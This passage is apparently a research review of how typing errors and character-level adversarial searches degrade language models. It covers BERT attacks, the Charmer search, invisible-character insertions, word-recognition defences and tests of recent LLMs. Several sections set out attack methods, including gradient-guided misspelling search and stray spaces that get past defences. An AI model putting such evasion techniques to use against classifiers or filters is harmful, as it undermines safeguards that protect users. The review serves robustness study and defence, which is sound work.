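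Some insertions can do a lot of damage. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, inserted punctuation marks and spaces into words, as people do on social media to get past filters. This was among the most damaging of their ten kinds of noise for RoBERTa. When the model had to label each word as a noun, verb and so on, its score fell by more than 80% at the highest level of noise. Removing the last letter of words was one of the milder changes, and keyboard substitutions were in the middle.

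Eger and Benz warn that the amounts of noise are not comparable. At the highest level, they altered 80% of the words and inserted a symbol into each gap between letters with a probability of 80%. "Harmless" has seven such gaps, so it would gain between five and six symbols on average, while truncation would remove only one letter. The result therefore can't show that one inserted symbol is worse than one deleted letter. It does mean that the finding that insertions are mild applies only to single extra letters, the only kind that Moradi and Samwald tested.

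### Keyboard substitutions and transpositions

In Moradi and Samwald's test, keyboard substitutions were only 0.7 points worse than transpositions on average. Aspillaga and colleagues found a much larger difference in the same direction when they put an error into every word of a passage. They left the questions clean and changed the reference answers to match the corrupted passage, which avoids the scoring problem with copied answers. The scores are the percentages of answers that matched exactly:

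| Model | Clean | Transposition | Inner letters shuffled | Keyboard substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 85.8 | 46.1 | 32.2 | 30.4 |
| XLNet | 85.2 | 43.0 | 31.9 | 27.2 |
| BERT | 82.5 | 33.8 | 28.6 | 23.1 |

Keyboard substitutions were worse than transpositions by 11 to 16 points. One wrong letter per word did more harm than even shuffling all the letters between the first and the last. Aspillaga and colleagues had expected transpositions to be worse because they change two characters instead of one. They suggest that the tokens of a transposed word may be closer in meaning to the original ones, or that the models' training text may have contained more transpositions than keyboard substitutions, but they did not test either explanation.

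Another possible explanation is the treatment of short words. Aspillaga and colleagues took their kinds of noise from Belinkov and Bisk, whose transpositions skipped words of fewer than four letters, while their keyboard substitutions did not. If Aspillaga and colleagues kept this rule, their passages with transpositions contained many more intact words than those with substitutions. In one sentence from a sample passage, about the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, 8 of the 15 words have fewer than four letters. Shuffling the inner letters also leaves words of up to three letters intact, so the rule could help explain both comparisons.

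Korean text gave the opposite order. *KOMBO* compares the edit types on natural language inference in BERT-style models, averaging over three training runs. The standard model, which reads word pieces, scored 73.3% on clean text. At a typo rate of 20%, it scored 67.2% with either insertions or keyboard substitutions, 62.5% with transpositions and 62.1% with deletions. Transpositions and deletions lowered the score nearly twice as much as the other two types. A model that reads individual Korean letters showed the same pattern, losing about 2 points with insertions or substitutions and about 8 with transpositions or deletions. Splitting words into unfamiliar pieces therefore can't be the main cause of the difference.

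The Korean writing system may explain this result. It combines two or three letters into a block that stands for a syllable, and each key on the keyboard types one letter. If the test inserted and substituted single letters but moved and deleted whole blocks, the transpositions and deletions changed more of the text, so the test compared errors of different sizes.

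## When the most damaging error is searched for

Two studies searched for the typing errors that most often make BERT misjudge a film review. Insertions did the most harm in one study and the least in the other, where keyboard substitutions did the most. The searches allowed different misspellings, and the number available for each edit type can explain much of the disagreement.

### What a worst-case score means

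Pruthi and colleagues define a model's robustness R as

R = E_s [ min 1[C(s′) = y] ], with the minimum over all s′ in A(s)

Here s is a text, A(s) is the set of its permitted misspellings, C(s′) is the model's answer to a misspelled version s′, and y is the right answer. The bracket 1[…] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E_s is the average over all texts. A text therefore counts as right only if the model answers every permitted misspelling correctly.

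A test with random noise averages the model's score over the possible misspellings, while a search for the most damaging error takes the lowest score. Suppose a review has 2,000 possible insertions and only one makes the model answer wrongly. The review adds 0.9995 to the expected score under random noise and 0 to the worst-case score. If a model scores 46% after a search, 46% of the texts have no harmful misspelling of the permitted kind. Each of the other 54% may have only one or hundreds.

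The two kinds of score also have different lower limits. On a task with two equally common answers, a model that guesses scores about 50% with random noise. A search can push the score well below that, since it needs only one misspelling that leads to a wrong guess. But a model that labels every review as positive still scores 50% under any search, because no misspelling changes its answer.

### One and two errors in a film review

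In their main test, Pruthi and colleagues used a BERT model fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative, which was 90.3% accurate on clean text. Their search could edit only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and it skipped very common words. For each edit type, it tried every permitted edit in a review until one changed the model's answer.

Trying every pair of errors would take too long. For two errors, the search kept the single edit that had lowered the model's confidence most and then tried every edit in the remaining words. It can miss the worst pair, so the true two-error scores may be lower than these:

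| Edit type allowed | Accuracy after one error | After two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition | 64.1% | 47.4% |
| Deletion | 59.2% | 39.9% |
| Keyboard substitution | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| Insertion | 46.2% | 26.4% |
| Any of the four | 45.8% | 24.6% |

The edit types differ mainly in how much the first error lowers the score, from 26 points for a transposition to 44 for an insertion. The second error lowers it by another 17 to 20 points, whatever its type.

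A search that could use all four types of edit did only 0.4 points more damage than one limited to insertions. An insertion could spoil nearly every review that a single edit of any type could spoil.

The errors rarely changed the meaning for people. In a small check, readers found the original opinion in 48 of 50 altered reviews that the model had misclassified, and in 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

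### How much the number of tries matters

Pruthi and colleagues explain the ranking by the number of different inputs that each edit type offers, which under their rules ranges from 6 transpositions of "beautiful" to 201 insertions. They also ran the search on three older networks that take in words in different ways, which gives some evidence for this explanation. The scores are for one error:

| What the model reads | Clean | Transposition | Deletion | Keyboard substitution | Insertion |
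|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| Whole words and letters | 80.5 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Letters | 70.3 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 33.8 |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 46.2 |

An attacker should gain little from extra tries against the whole-word model, because it treats nearly all misspellings alike. Its scores for insertions and transpositions differ by only 4.3 points, compared with 17.9 for BERT and 19.8 for the model that reads letters. Some of that difference may come from misspellings that happen to be other words the model knows, which an attacker is more likely to find with more tries.

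Extra tries help the search much less than you would expect from their number, though. Of the reviews that BERT classified correctly on clean text, it misclassified about 34% after the search through deletions and 49% after the search through insertions. If every try were independent and all reviews were equally fragile, these figures would imply that, for words like "beautiful", a single random deletion is about 18 times as harmful as a single random insertion. But when Moradi and Samwald made random errors in film reviews, deletions lowered their transformers' scores by 16.1 points and insertions by 14.9. These assumptions must therefore be badly wrong, probably because different letters inserted in the same gap often have the same effect and some reviews are far more fragile than others.

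The number of tries might also explain why deletions did more harm than transpositions. "Beautiful" has seven permitted deletions and six transpositions, while a four-letter word has two deletions and one transposition. If a single deletion and a single transposition were equally harmful, the same calculation would put the transposition score at about 63% with six transpositions for every seven deletions, and at about 68% with two for every three. The actual score was 64.1%, which is between these, so BERT's results don't clearly show that a single deletion is more harmful than a single transposition.

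### The opposite ranking

Sun and colleagues also tested BERT on film reviews, but their search worked on one word at a time. It first calculated a gradient for each token, which measures how strongly a small change in the token's numerical representation would affect the model's error. It then took the word containing the token with the largest gradient and tried a list of misspellings in turn. If one changed the model's answer, the search stopped. Otherwise it was meant to keep the most harmful misspelling and move on to the next word, up to a set number of errors. (The published pseudocode never updates the score to beat, probably by mistake, so as printed it would keep the last misspelling on the list.) In other runs, the search took the word with the smallest gradient or a random word.

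The misspellings included the four edit types, errors based on pronunciation and common misspellings from a Wikipedia list. Keyboard substitutions did the most harm and insertions the least. Sun and colleagues argue that substitutions produce unusual strings, such as "0wn", with a zero, or "9wn" for "own". The 0 and 9 keys are just above the letter o.

Digits are rare inside English words, so inserting one produces an unusual string, such as "o9wn", just as substituting one does. The rarity of digits can therefore explain the ranking only if the search used digits in substitutions but seldom in insertions. The published examples fit this condition, since their insertions all double an existing letter ("ooh", "applee" and "robustnesss").

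The explanation for insertions, that an extra letter at the end of a word often leaves BERT's tokens intact, doesn't apply to the search by Pruthi and colleagues, who allowed no insertions there. Their rules would also have excluded "0wn", because it changes the first letter of a three-letter word. The main differences between the two searches were:

| | Pruthi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
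|---|---|---|
| Words | Any word of four or more letters, except very common ones | One word at a time, chosen by gradient or at random |
| Letters | Inner letters only | First and last letters too |
| Insertions | Any letter | Limited by the keyboard, with doubled letters as examples |
| Substitutions | Neighbouring keys | Neighbouring keys, including digits |
| Most harmful type | Insertion | Keyboard substitution |

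Sun and colleagues do not state how many misspellings of each type their search tried. If its insertions were mostly doubled letters, "beautiful" would have only 9, compared with more than 40 keyboard substitutions if neighbouring keys include digits and letters in the rows above and below. In both studies, the most harmful error type would then be the one with the most possible misspellings.

On the same assumption, "beautiful" has 9 insertions and 9 deletions, but insertions did less harm. This agrees with the random-error tests and with the argument that a reader can ignore an extra letter. The evidence is indirect, because insertions in this study could also add spaces, and other keyboard-based insertions would increase the count. Running both sets of rules on the same copy of BERT would show how much of the conflict comes from the choice of letters and how much from the choice of words.

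Sun and colleagues' scores also raise doubt about the size of the random-error effects. When their search tried a list of misspellings for a randomly chosen word, one error lowered BERT's accuracy by only 6.8 points, from 92.9% to 86.1%. A single random error, made without a search, lowered the scores of Moradi and Samwald's transformers on film reviews by about 15 points or more. The models and test sets differed, but a search should normally do more damage than a random error.

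### Restoring words before the model reads them

Pruthi and colleagues tried to stop their own attack by placing a word-recognition network in front of the classifier. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them. It uses these and the surrounding words to predict which of 10,000 words the writer intended. The researchers trained it on film reviews with errors of all four types.

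The network cannot identify every word, and they compared three ways of handling the rest. It could pass the word on as typed, ask a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replace the word with "a", which is equally common in positive and negative reviews. They also tested a spell checker, After the Deadline, and two kinds of extra training for BERT itself. One used random misspellings and the other used misspellings that had fooled the model. These are BERT's scores after one searched error:

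| Defence | Clean | Transposition | Deletion | Keyboard substitution | Insertion | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.7 | 57.7 | 43.6 | 41.0 |
| Training on harmful misspellings | 89.6 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| Spell checker | 89.0 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Recognition, unknown words as typed | 89.8 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
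| Recognition, second network | 89.3 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 73.0 |
| Recognition, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 75.0 |

With the last defence, transpositions do no harm at all, because the network ignores the order of the inner letters.

Training on random misspellings lowered the score for insertions by 2.6 points but raised the scores for the other three types by about 3 or 4. Training examples can cover only a small share of the possible insertions, so a search can still find many that training did not cover. With the spell checker as the defence, deletions became the most harmful type.

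The second recognition network made fewer mistakes than the version that writes "a" (6.9 wrong words in 100 compared with 10.6), but it protected BERT less well. To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues introduced the measure of sensitivity mentioned earlier. They took one random word from each text, made all n of its misspellings of a given type, and calculated

S = E_s [ u(s′₁, …, s′ₙ) / n ]

where u is the number of different inputs that reach the classifier after word recognition. For insertions, S was 1.3% with the second network and 0.8% with "a", so the second network left an attacker more ways to influence the classifier.

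These percentages are misleading for comparisons between edit types because n differs so much. If the network restores all six transpositions of "beautiful" to the same word, S is 1/6, or 17%. If it does the same for all 201 insertions, S is 0.5%. Multiplying by n gives the number of different inputs an attacker has left. Applying the published averages to "beautiful" gives these rough figures:

| Edit type | Possible misspellings | Inputs left, unknown words as typed | Inputs left, unknown words become "a" |
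|---|---|---|---|
| Transposition | 6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Deletion | 7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Keyboard substitution | 13 to 30 | 3.5 to 8 | 1 to 2 |
| Insertion | 201 | 39 | 1.6 |

The defence that writes "a" gives every edit type nearly the same number of effective tries. The gap between deletions and insertions also shrinks, from 13.0 points without a defence to 8.5 when the network passes on unknown words as typed and 3.1 when it replaces them with "a". Better restoration of insertions can't explain the drop to 3.1, since this version of the network makes almost as many mistakes after insertions (10.8 words in 100) as after deletions (10.9). This is the best evidence in the study that insertions did so much harm mainly because the search could try so many of them.

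The remaining 3.1 points could have the same cause. Even with an average of 1.6 inputs, there can be a few words for which one unusual insertion out of 200 leads the network to a wrong word, and a search will find that insertion. The 0.8-point difference between keyboard substitutions and insertions may be chance, because each score near 78% has a standard error of about 1 point on the standard test set of 1,821 reviews.

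With this defence, searching through all four error types did 3.0 points more damage than searching through insertions alone, compared with 0.4 points without it. Some reviews withstood every insertion but failed after a deletion or substitution.

### Giving each edit type the same number of tries

A direct test would draw k random misspellings of each type for every review and keep the most harmful of each type. With k = 1 this is ordinary random noise, and larger values make it more like a search. If insertions still did the most harm, the number of possible insertions could not be the reason.

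A tester with a complete list of which misspellings change the model's answer could also calculate how likely a random search is to find one. If h out of N misspellings change the answer, a random sample of k contains at least one of them with probability 1 − C(N − h, k)/C(N, k), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. For example, ten words like "beautiful" have 70 permitted deletions and 2,010 insertions. If 2 of the deletions and 20 of the insertions change the answer, a full search succeeds with either type, but ten random tries succeed 27% of the time with deletions and about 10% with insertions. Pruthi and colleagues' search stopped at the first success, so it didn't produce a complete list.

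A later attack, Charmer, comes closer to comparing insertions and substitutions on equal terms. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a search that treats insertions, deletions and substitutions as one operation, replacement. Charmer places an invisible marker in every gap of the text, including both ends, so "Hello" has five letters and six markers, or 11 positions in all. Replacing a marker with a letter is an insertion, replacing a letter with a marker is a deletion, and replacing one letter with another is a substitution. A transposition usually takes two edits.

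Charmer first tests each position with a space and keeps the 20 where this disturbs the model most. It then tries every character that occurs in the dataset at those positions, keeps the most harmful edit and repeats the process. The film-review dataset has 55 different characters, so Charmer tries 55 insertions at each selected gap, and 54 substitutions and one deletion at each selected letter. It therefore tries far fewer deletions than substitutions, and nearly equal numbers of substitutions and insertions if it selects gaps and letters equally often.

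With up to ten edits, this search changed BERT's answer for every review BERT had classified correctly, using 1.47 edits on average. A faster version succeeded on 95% of reviews with Llama 2-Chat 7B, a much larger model from 2023.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that the most common edits were insertions of punctuation marks and other special characters. This is weak evidence for Pruthi and colleagues' ranking, because the counting method favours insertions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues counted each pair of old and new characters separately. With 55 characters, there are 55 possible insertions and 2,970 possible substitutions. If the search had made 1,000 edits of each type, the average insertion would appear 18 times and the average substitution less than once, so insertions would lead the list anyway. In the twelve examples they print for the four datasets other than news, nine sentences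 contain substitutions and three contain insertions. Twelve examples are too few to establish a ranking, but they give no sign that insertions dominate when substitutions can use any character.

Other studies don't show which edit type is most harmful either. DeepWordBug, from 2018, picks the most important words and then makes a random typo in each. It could easily give every edit type one try, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues report its results with the types mixed. *CERT-ED* (2024) instead certifies that a classifier's answer will withstand attacks up to a given edit distance. This guarantee covers several edit types at once, so it doesn't rank them. There seems to be no published comparison that gives each type the same number of tries.

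The Charmer attack also exposed a limit of the word-recognition defence. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues kept to rules like those of Pruthi and colleagues, with up to ten edits per review, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 70%. Allowing characters other than lowercase letters raised the rate to 99%, as did allowing changes to the first letter, while allowing changes to the last letter raised it to 94%. Spaces were especially effective, and a single stray space can be enough to get past the defence. The network restored "ch rming", with a space in place of the a, as "cold running". The high scores after word recognition therefore apply to errors in the inner letters of a word.

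## What tests of current large models show

Recent tests use much larger models than BERT, but few measure each type of edit separately. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, applied one type at a time to school mathematics problems. Deletions did the most harm and insertions the least, which broadly matches Moradi and Samwald's results for smaller models.

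Other studies give separate results for only some of the error types. Altıntaş and colleagues separate keyboard errors from deletions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) and *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of attention inside models, both compare substitutions with transpositions. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares keyboard substitutions with substitutions of any character, so its results don't show how substitutions rank against the other types.

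Zhao and colleagues pool all four error types, and *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) pools keyboard substitutions with doubled letters. Pooled results can't rank the error types, but they show how total damage varies with task, model and language. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected.

### One edit type at a time

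Zhuo and colleagues used about 1,300 test problems from GSM8K, a larger collection of primary-school word problems. In one, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the model has to work out the total. The researchers put errors only into words of at least three letters, so the digits stayed intact. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they didn't protect number words, so a misspelt "half" can make a problem unsolvable.

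They raised the share of damaged words in steps from 30% to 100%. Even with every word damaged, no single edit type lowered accuracy by more than 40%. They published these scores only as a graph and didn't name the model. Most of their other single-model tests used Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba.

The rules again differ by error type. Deletions never remove the first or last letter of a word, while substitutions can change any letter. This difference should make deletions less harmful, so it can't explain why they did the most harm.

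The rule for substitutions may also have made them milder. Each letter can be replaced only by characters from a fixed list of lookalikes and nearby keys, usually about five per letter. An a, for example, can become @, 4, q, s or z. Each new character therefore has fewer possible originals than if any letter could replace any other, so unrestricted substitutions might do as much harm as deletions, or more.

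The result for insertions is easier to interpret. The extra letter can be any letter of the alphabet, so the rules don't make insertions especially easy to undo. Insertions still did the least harm, as expected from the number of possible originals.

In their main test, Zhuo and colleagues put all four types of error into each damaged word. If each type alone left 60% of the correct answers intact and the effects were independent, all four together would leave 13% (0.6⁴). Qwen3-30B scored only 1.1% when every eligible word had all four.

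Moradi and Samwald found the opposite pattern, with the second, third and fourth errors adding little. But they spread up to four errors over a whole text, and a word is usually still recognisable with one error but often not with four.

### Lost letters and shuffled letters

After all four errors, a five-letter word has three of its original letters left, and a three-letter word such as "how" has only one. Zhuo and colleagues also tried shuffling all the letters of a word, which keeps every letter but destroys the order. These are the percentages of problems solved:

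| Model | Clean | Four errors in 30% of words | Four errors in every word | 30% of words shuffled | Every word shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 87.5 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 85.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 79.8 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 71.6 | 40.7 |

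"Every word" means every word of three or more letters. In the row marked "reasoning", the model works through the problem at length before it answers.

Shuffling the letters in every word lowered the score of DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning by only 4 points, while four errors per word lowered it by 78. Which letters are present evidently affects this model much more than their order does. That suggests a single transposition should do little harm, although Zhuo and colleagues did not report results for separate edit types for this model.

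The comparison is limited partly because three-letter words have only six arrangements, so a shuffle leaves a word like "how" unchanged one time in six. Shuffling also harms weaker models much more. Llama's score, for example, fell 58 points when every word was shuffled. In an earlier test, *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that models generally performed better when whole tokens changed places than when letters did.

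Reasoning doesn't always help either. With every word shuffled, Qwen3-235B scored 58.0% with reasoning and 71.6% without it.

Larger models were generally more robust. With four errors in 30% of words, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 71% of its clean score, and the 32-billion-parameter version lost 35%. Qwen3-235B was an exception. It lost 47%, more than the 32-billion-parameter model, possibly because it uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for any one token.

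### Invisible insertions

Zhuo and colleagues also tested a more extreme form of insertion, adding one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one, including spaces. These characters, called variation selectors, normally specify which version of a symbol to display. A person sees the ordinary text, but the model receives two to four times as many characters.

| Model | Clean | One per character | Two | Three |
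|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

These scores don't contradict the finding that insertions are the mildest type of typing error. With three insertions per character, a five-letter word gains 15 characters, whereas an insertion typo adds one. The two tables use different amounts of noise, so they can't show whether insertions or other errors are worse.

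Tests of current large models show that the kind of noise can change which model looks more robust. Zhuo and colleagues describe the Llama models as less robust than Qwen3 and DeepSeek. That is true for invisible characters, but Llama 3.1 70B beat both Qwen3 models in the table on misspelt words. Llama also received its instructions in English, while the other models received theirs in Chinese.

Insertions do much less harm when the model can distinguish the extra characters from the original text. In one comparison, Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when the inserted invisible character was always the same and 2.2% when it varied among all 256 variation selectors. But inserting the same visible character, an A, after every character of the text lowered the score to 3.2%. Inserting two As did less damage than one, apparently because the tokenizer often merged a single A with the letter next to it.

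When one invisible character followed each visible one, telling Qwen3-30B to remove the meaningless characters raised its score from 43.4% to 66.0%, and including a worked example in the prompt raised it to 78.8%. For problems with four errors in 30% of words, telling the model to rewrite the text before solving them made almost no difference (48.2% and 48.7%).

This fits the idea that a model can ignore extra characters but can't always recover missing ones. Another reason is that Qwen3-30B already tried to rewrite 97% of the misspelt problems without being told to, compared with 67% of those with invisible characters, so the instruction had less room to help with misspellings.

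The length of the text mattered too. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade game before each problem. When an invisible character followed each visible one, the longest version of the story lowered Qwen3-30B's score from 43.4% to 5.2%. When 30% of words contained four errors each, the same story raised the score from 48.2% to 59.1%. They don't explain this increase.

### Fourteen tokenizers

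Altıntaş and colleagues tested fourteen models that are identical except for their tokenizers. The models have only about a billion parameters each, but comparing them shows whether the ranking of error types depends on the tokenizer. The test is built from 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, which native speakers altered by hand in five languages.

The table gives the average relative drop in accuracy across the fourteen models. A dash means the test has no such category for that language.

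| Noise | English | Italian | Turkish | Farsi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard errors | 18% | 18% | 24% | 26% | 19% |
| Character deletion | 13% | – | – | – | – |
| Typos | 15% | 23% | 17% | – | – |
| Scanning errors, such as 0 for O | 16% | – | – | – | 24% |
| Space removal | 17% | – | – | – | 53% |

No type is consistently the worst. Altıntaş and colleagues found that keyboard errors did more harm than typos in English and Turkish, but less in Italian. Their "typos" may be mostly transpositions, since the English example turns "doctor" into "doctro", but they don't define the category that narrowly.

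In English, keyboard errors were worse than deletions for nine of the fourteen models, and deletions were worse for the other five, including those with the GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 tokenizers. The average order is the reverse of what Zhuo and colleagues found, but it is based on only about 28 questions per category, because the English part of the test has 1,180 examples in 42 categories. At that size, the gap between 18% and 13% is one or two questions per model. All fourteen models also answered the same questions, so averaging their scores doesn't remove the effect of an unusually hard set of misspellings.

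The 53% drop for Chinese comes from the change of script rather than from missing spaces. Chinese text normally has no spaces between words, so the test uses Pinyin, the spelling of Chinese in Roman letters. In a separate test, Pinyin with spaces caused an even larger drop of 60%.

There is no category for single inserted letters in English. The closest is letters repeated for emphasis, which lowered accuracy by 21%, but these words can gain several letters at once. Much heavier insertions lowered accuracy by 64% for spaced-out text and 67% for hyphenated text. As in Eger and Benz's test, insertions look harmful when each word contains many of them.

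The model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer lost 9% with deletions and 19% with keyboard errors. Karpukhin and colleagues' argument about shifted letters would lead us to expect deletions to harm this model more than substitutions. The result is weak evidence against that argument, because the difference is only two or three questions.

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The average drop across all the kinds of change in the benchmark was 26% for the 300-million- and 1-billion-parameter models and 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The improvement was mainly in the noise categories. Larger models may therefore become better at reading misspelt words without becoming much better at handling other unusual text.

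### Substitutions and transpositions in Japanese

People usually type Japanese in Roman letters, which a program called an input method editor converts into Japanese characters. One wrong key can therefore change several characters on the screen. For example, typing "h" instead of "t" turns "tango" ("word") into "hango", which the converter changed into a meaningless string in one of the test questions.

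Mibayashi and Ohshima introduced errors into the Roman letters and then converted the result. They tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. They put errors in about 10% of the suitable words or characters in the question and left the answer options unchanged.

Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 56.2% with transpositions and to 54.2% with substitutions. Substitutions lowered accuracy more than transpositions did for nine of the eleven models. This agrees with the Moradi and Samwald averages, in which keyboard substitutions did slightly more harm than transpositions.

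The 2-point difference is small, though. A single score near 55% on 384 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the models all answered the same questions. On one of the three question sets, which tests common sense, transpositions and substitutions had nearly the same effect (drops of 10.9 and 11.7 points).

The errors also differ from the usual English ones. The substitution rule replaces a vowel with another vowel or a consonant with another consonant, regardless of their positions on the keyboard. The transposition rule swaps two letters chosen at random, although the letters in the published examples are all adjacent. The conversion comes after the edit, so the test measures their combined damage.

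Three other kinds of error had almost no effect on average: words replaced by others with the same sound, English words typed in Japanese mode, and letters or digits in their wide Japanese form. Each can only affect questions that contain suitable words or symbols, so some of this apparent robustness may come from questions that changed little or not at all.

### Mixed errors in different tasks

Zhao and colleagues give no scores for the separate edit types, even in their appendix, but they do compare tasks, and found that natural language inference suffered least and arithmetic was among the most sensitive. With errors in 10% of words, the Qwen models' inference score hardly changed, while their score on Belebele, a reading test, fell from just over 50 to about 45. The Gemma models' arithmetic score fell from about 48 to 33 when 40% of the words had errors.

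Zhao and colleagues suggest that errors disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. An arithmetic problem does give a model more ways to fail, because misreading one relation, such as "half" or "each", makes every later step wrong. A few intact words may be enough for a model to decide whether two sentences contradict each other.

Text length may also contribute. At a typo rate of 10%, a pair of sentences with 20 words in total gets two errors, while a 50-word problem gets five. The models also had at most 200 tokens for an arithmetic answer. Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B usually restates a misspelt problem before solving it, and a model that does this may reach the limit before it finishes its answer.

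Guessing also makes some tasks look more robust than others, because a guess is right about 33% of the time in the inference task and almost never in arithmetic. The next table uses the scores of one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, averaged over English, French, German and Hindi where available. The last column shows the loss after the guessing level is subtracted from each score.

| Task | 10% of words | 40% | 70% | Relative loss from 10% to 70% | Same, above guessing level |
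|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 23% | 56% |
| Reading test | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 19% | 29% |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 28% | 66% |
| Arithmetic | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 28% | 28% |

The model's uncorrected score drops slightly more on arithmetic than on inference. After correcting for guessing, the score drops twice as much on inference as on arithmetic. This result comes from one model, and the correction assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options whenever it can't solve a question. Still, whether inference appears robust depends partly on how the test is scored.

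The general pattern also held on harder problems. Zhao and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in each of five languages. Accuracy generally fell as the typo rate rose, and the largest model was less affected than the smaller ones.

### Model size, training and language

Larger models lost a smaller share of their score in two of the three families that Zhao and colleagues tested. At a typo rate of 10%, the loss in the OLMo family fell from 9.5% for the smallest model to about 4% for the largest, and the Gemma family showed a similar decline. The Qwen family showed no such trend. Its smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%.

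Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text but gave no clear protection against typos. In some tests, tuned models lost at least as many points as untuned ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't reduce the loss either.

The relative losses at a typo rate of 10% also varied by language:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
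| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

A negative number means the score rose. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages with a lot of training text and a familiar script. The Gemma and OLMo results for English fit this, but the Qwen models lost more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. Not every task was available in every language, so some differences between rows may come from the tasks.

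The translation results fit their conclusion better. The typos were in the source text, and models handled them better when translating from English than when translating into English from another language.

### A score that rose with more typos

An informal 2026 experiment on Anthropic's Claude models shows how typos can change a model's score without changing its ability. The experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and mixed several kinds of typo. As the typo rate rose to 16%, the larger model, Claude Opus, lost 9% in accuracy, while the smaller Claude Haiku appeared to gain 22%.

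Haiku's gain came from the way answers were graded, not from better programming. Both models often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the grading program read only the last block. With more typos, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program missed fewer correct solutions. When the experimenters checked every block, the gain disappeared.

The same could happen in a comparison of edit types. If deletions made a model write one block and insertions made it write two, this grading program could make insertions look more harmful even if the model solved the same number of tasks with each.

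## Why a single letter can disturb a model

A common explanation for why typing errors harm language models is that a misspelling breaks a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. This helps explain why changing a few letters can do more damage than removing whole words. It explains much less about why some types of edit do more harm than others. Models that read single letters show much the same ranking of edit types as models that read longer tokens, and errors that break up a text equally can reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

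### Counting the tokens that change

Tao and colleagues measure the disruption with token-edit distance, which works like Levenshtein distance but counts tokens instead of letters. It is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean sequence into the corrupted one, divided by the length of the clean sequence. If "development" is one token and "develoment" is three, the misspelling requires three token edits (one replacement and two insertions), while removing the whole word takes only one.

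In one test they replaced each character with a random one with a probability of 10%, and in another they removed each word with the same probability. These are the token-edit distances:

| Tokenizer | Words removed | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Byte-pair encoding (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 |
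| Byte-pair encoding (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 |

Character noise disrupts tokens 6 to 10 times as much as word removal, largely because it affects more words. Replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. The gap is smaller per edit, since changing one character alters 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and removing one word alters 1.0 to 1.7.

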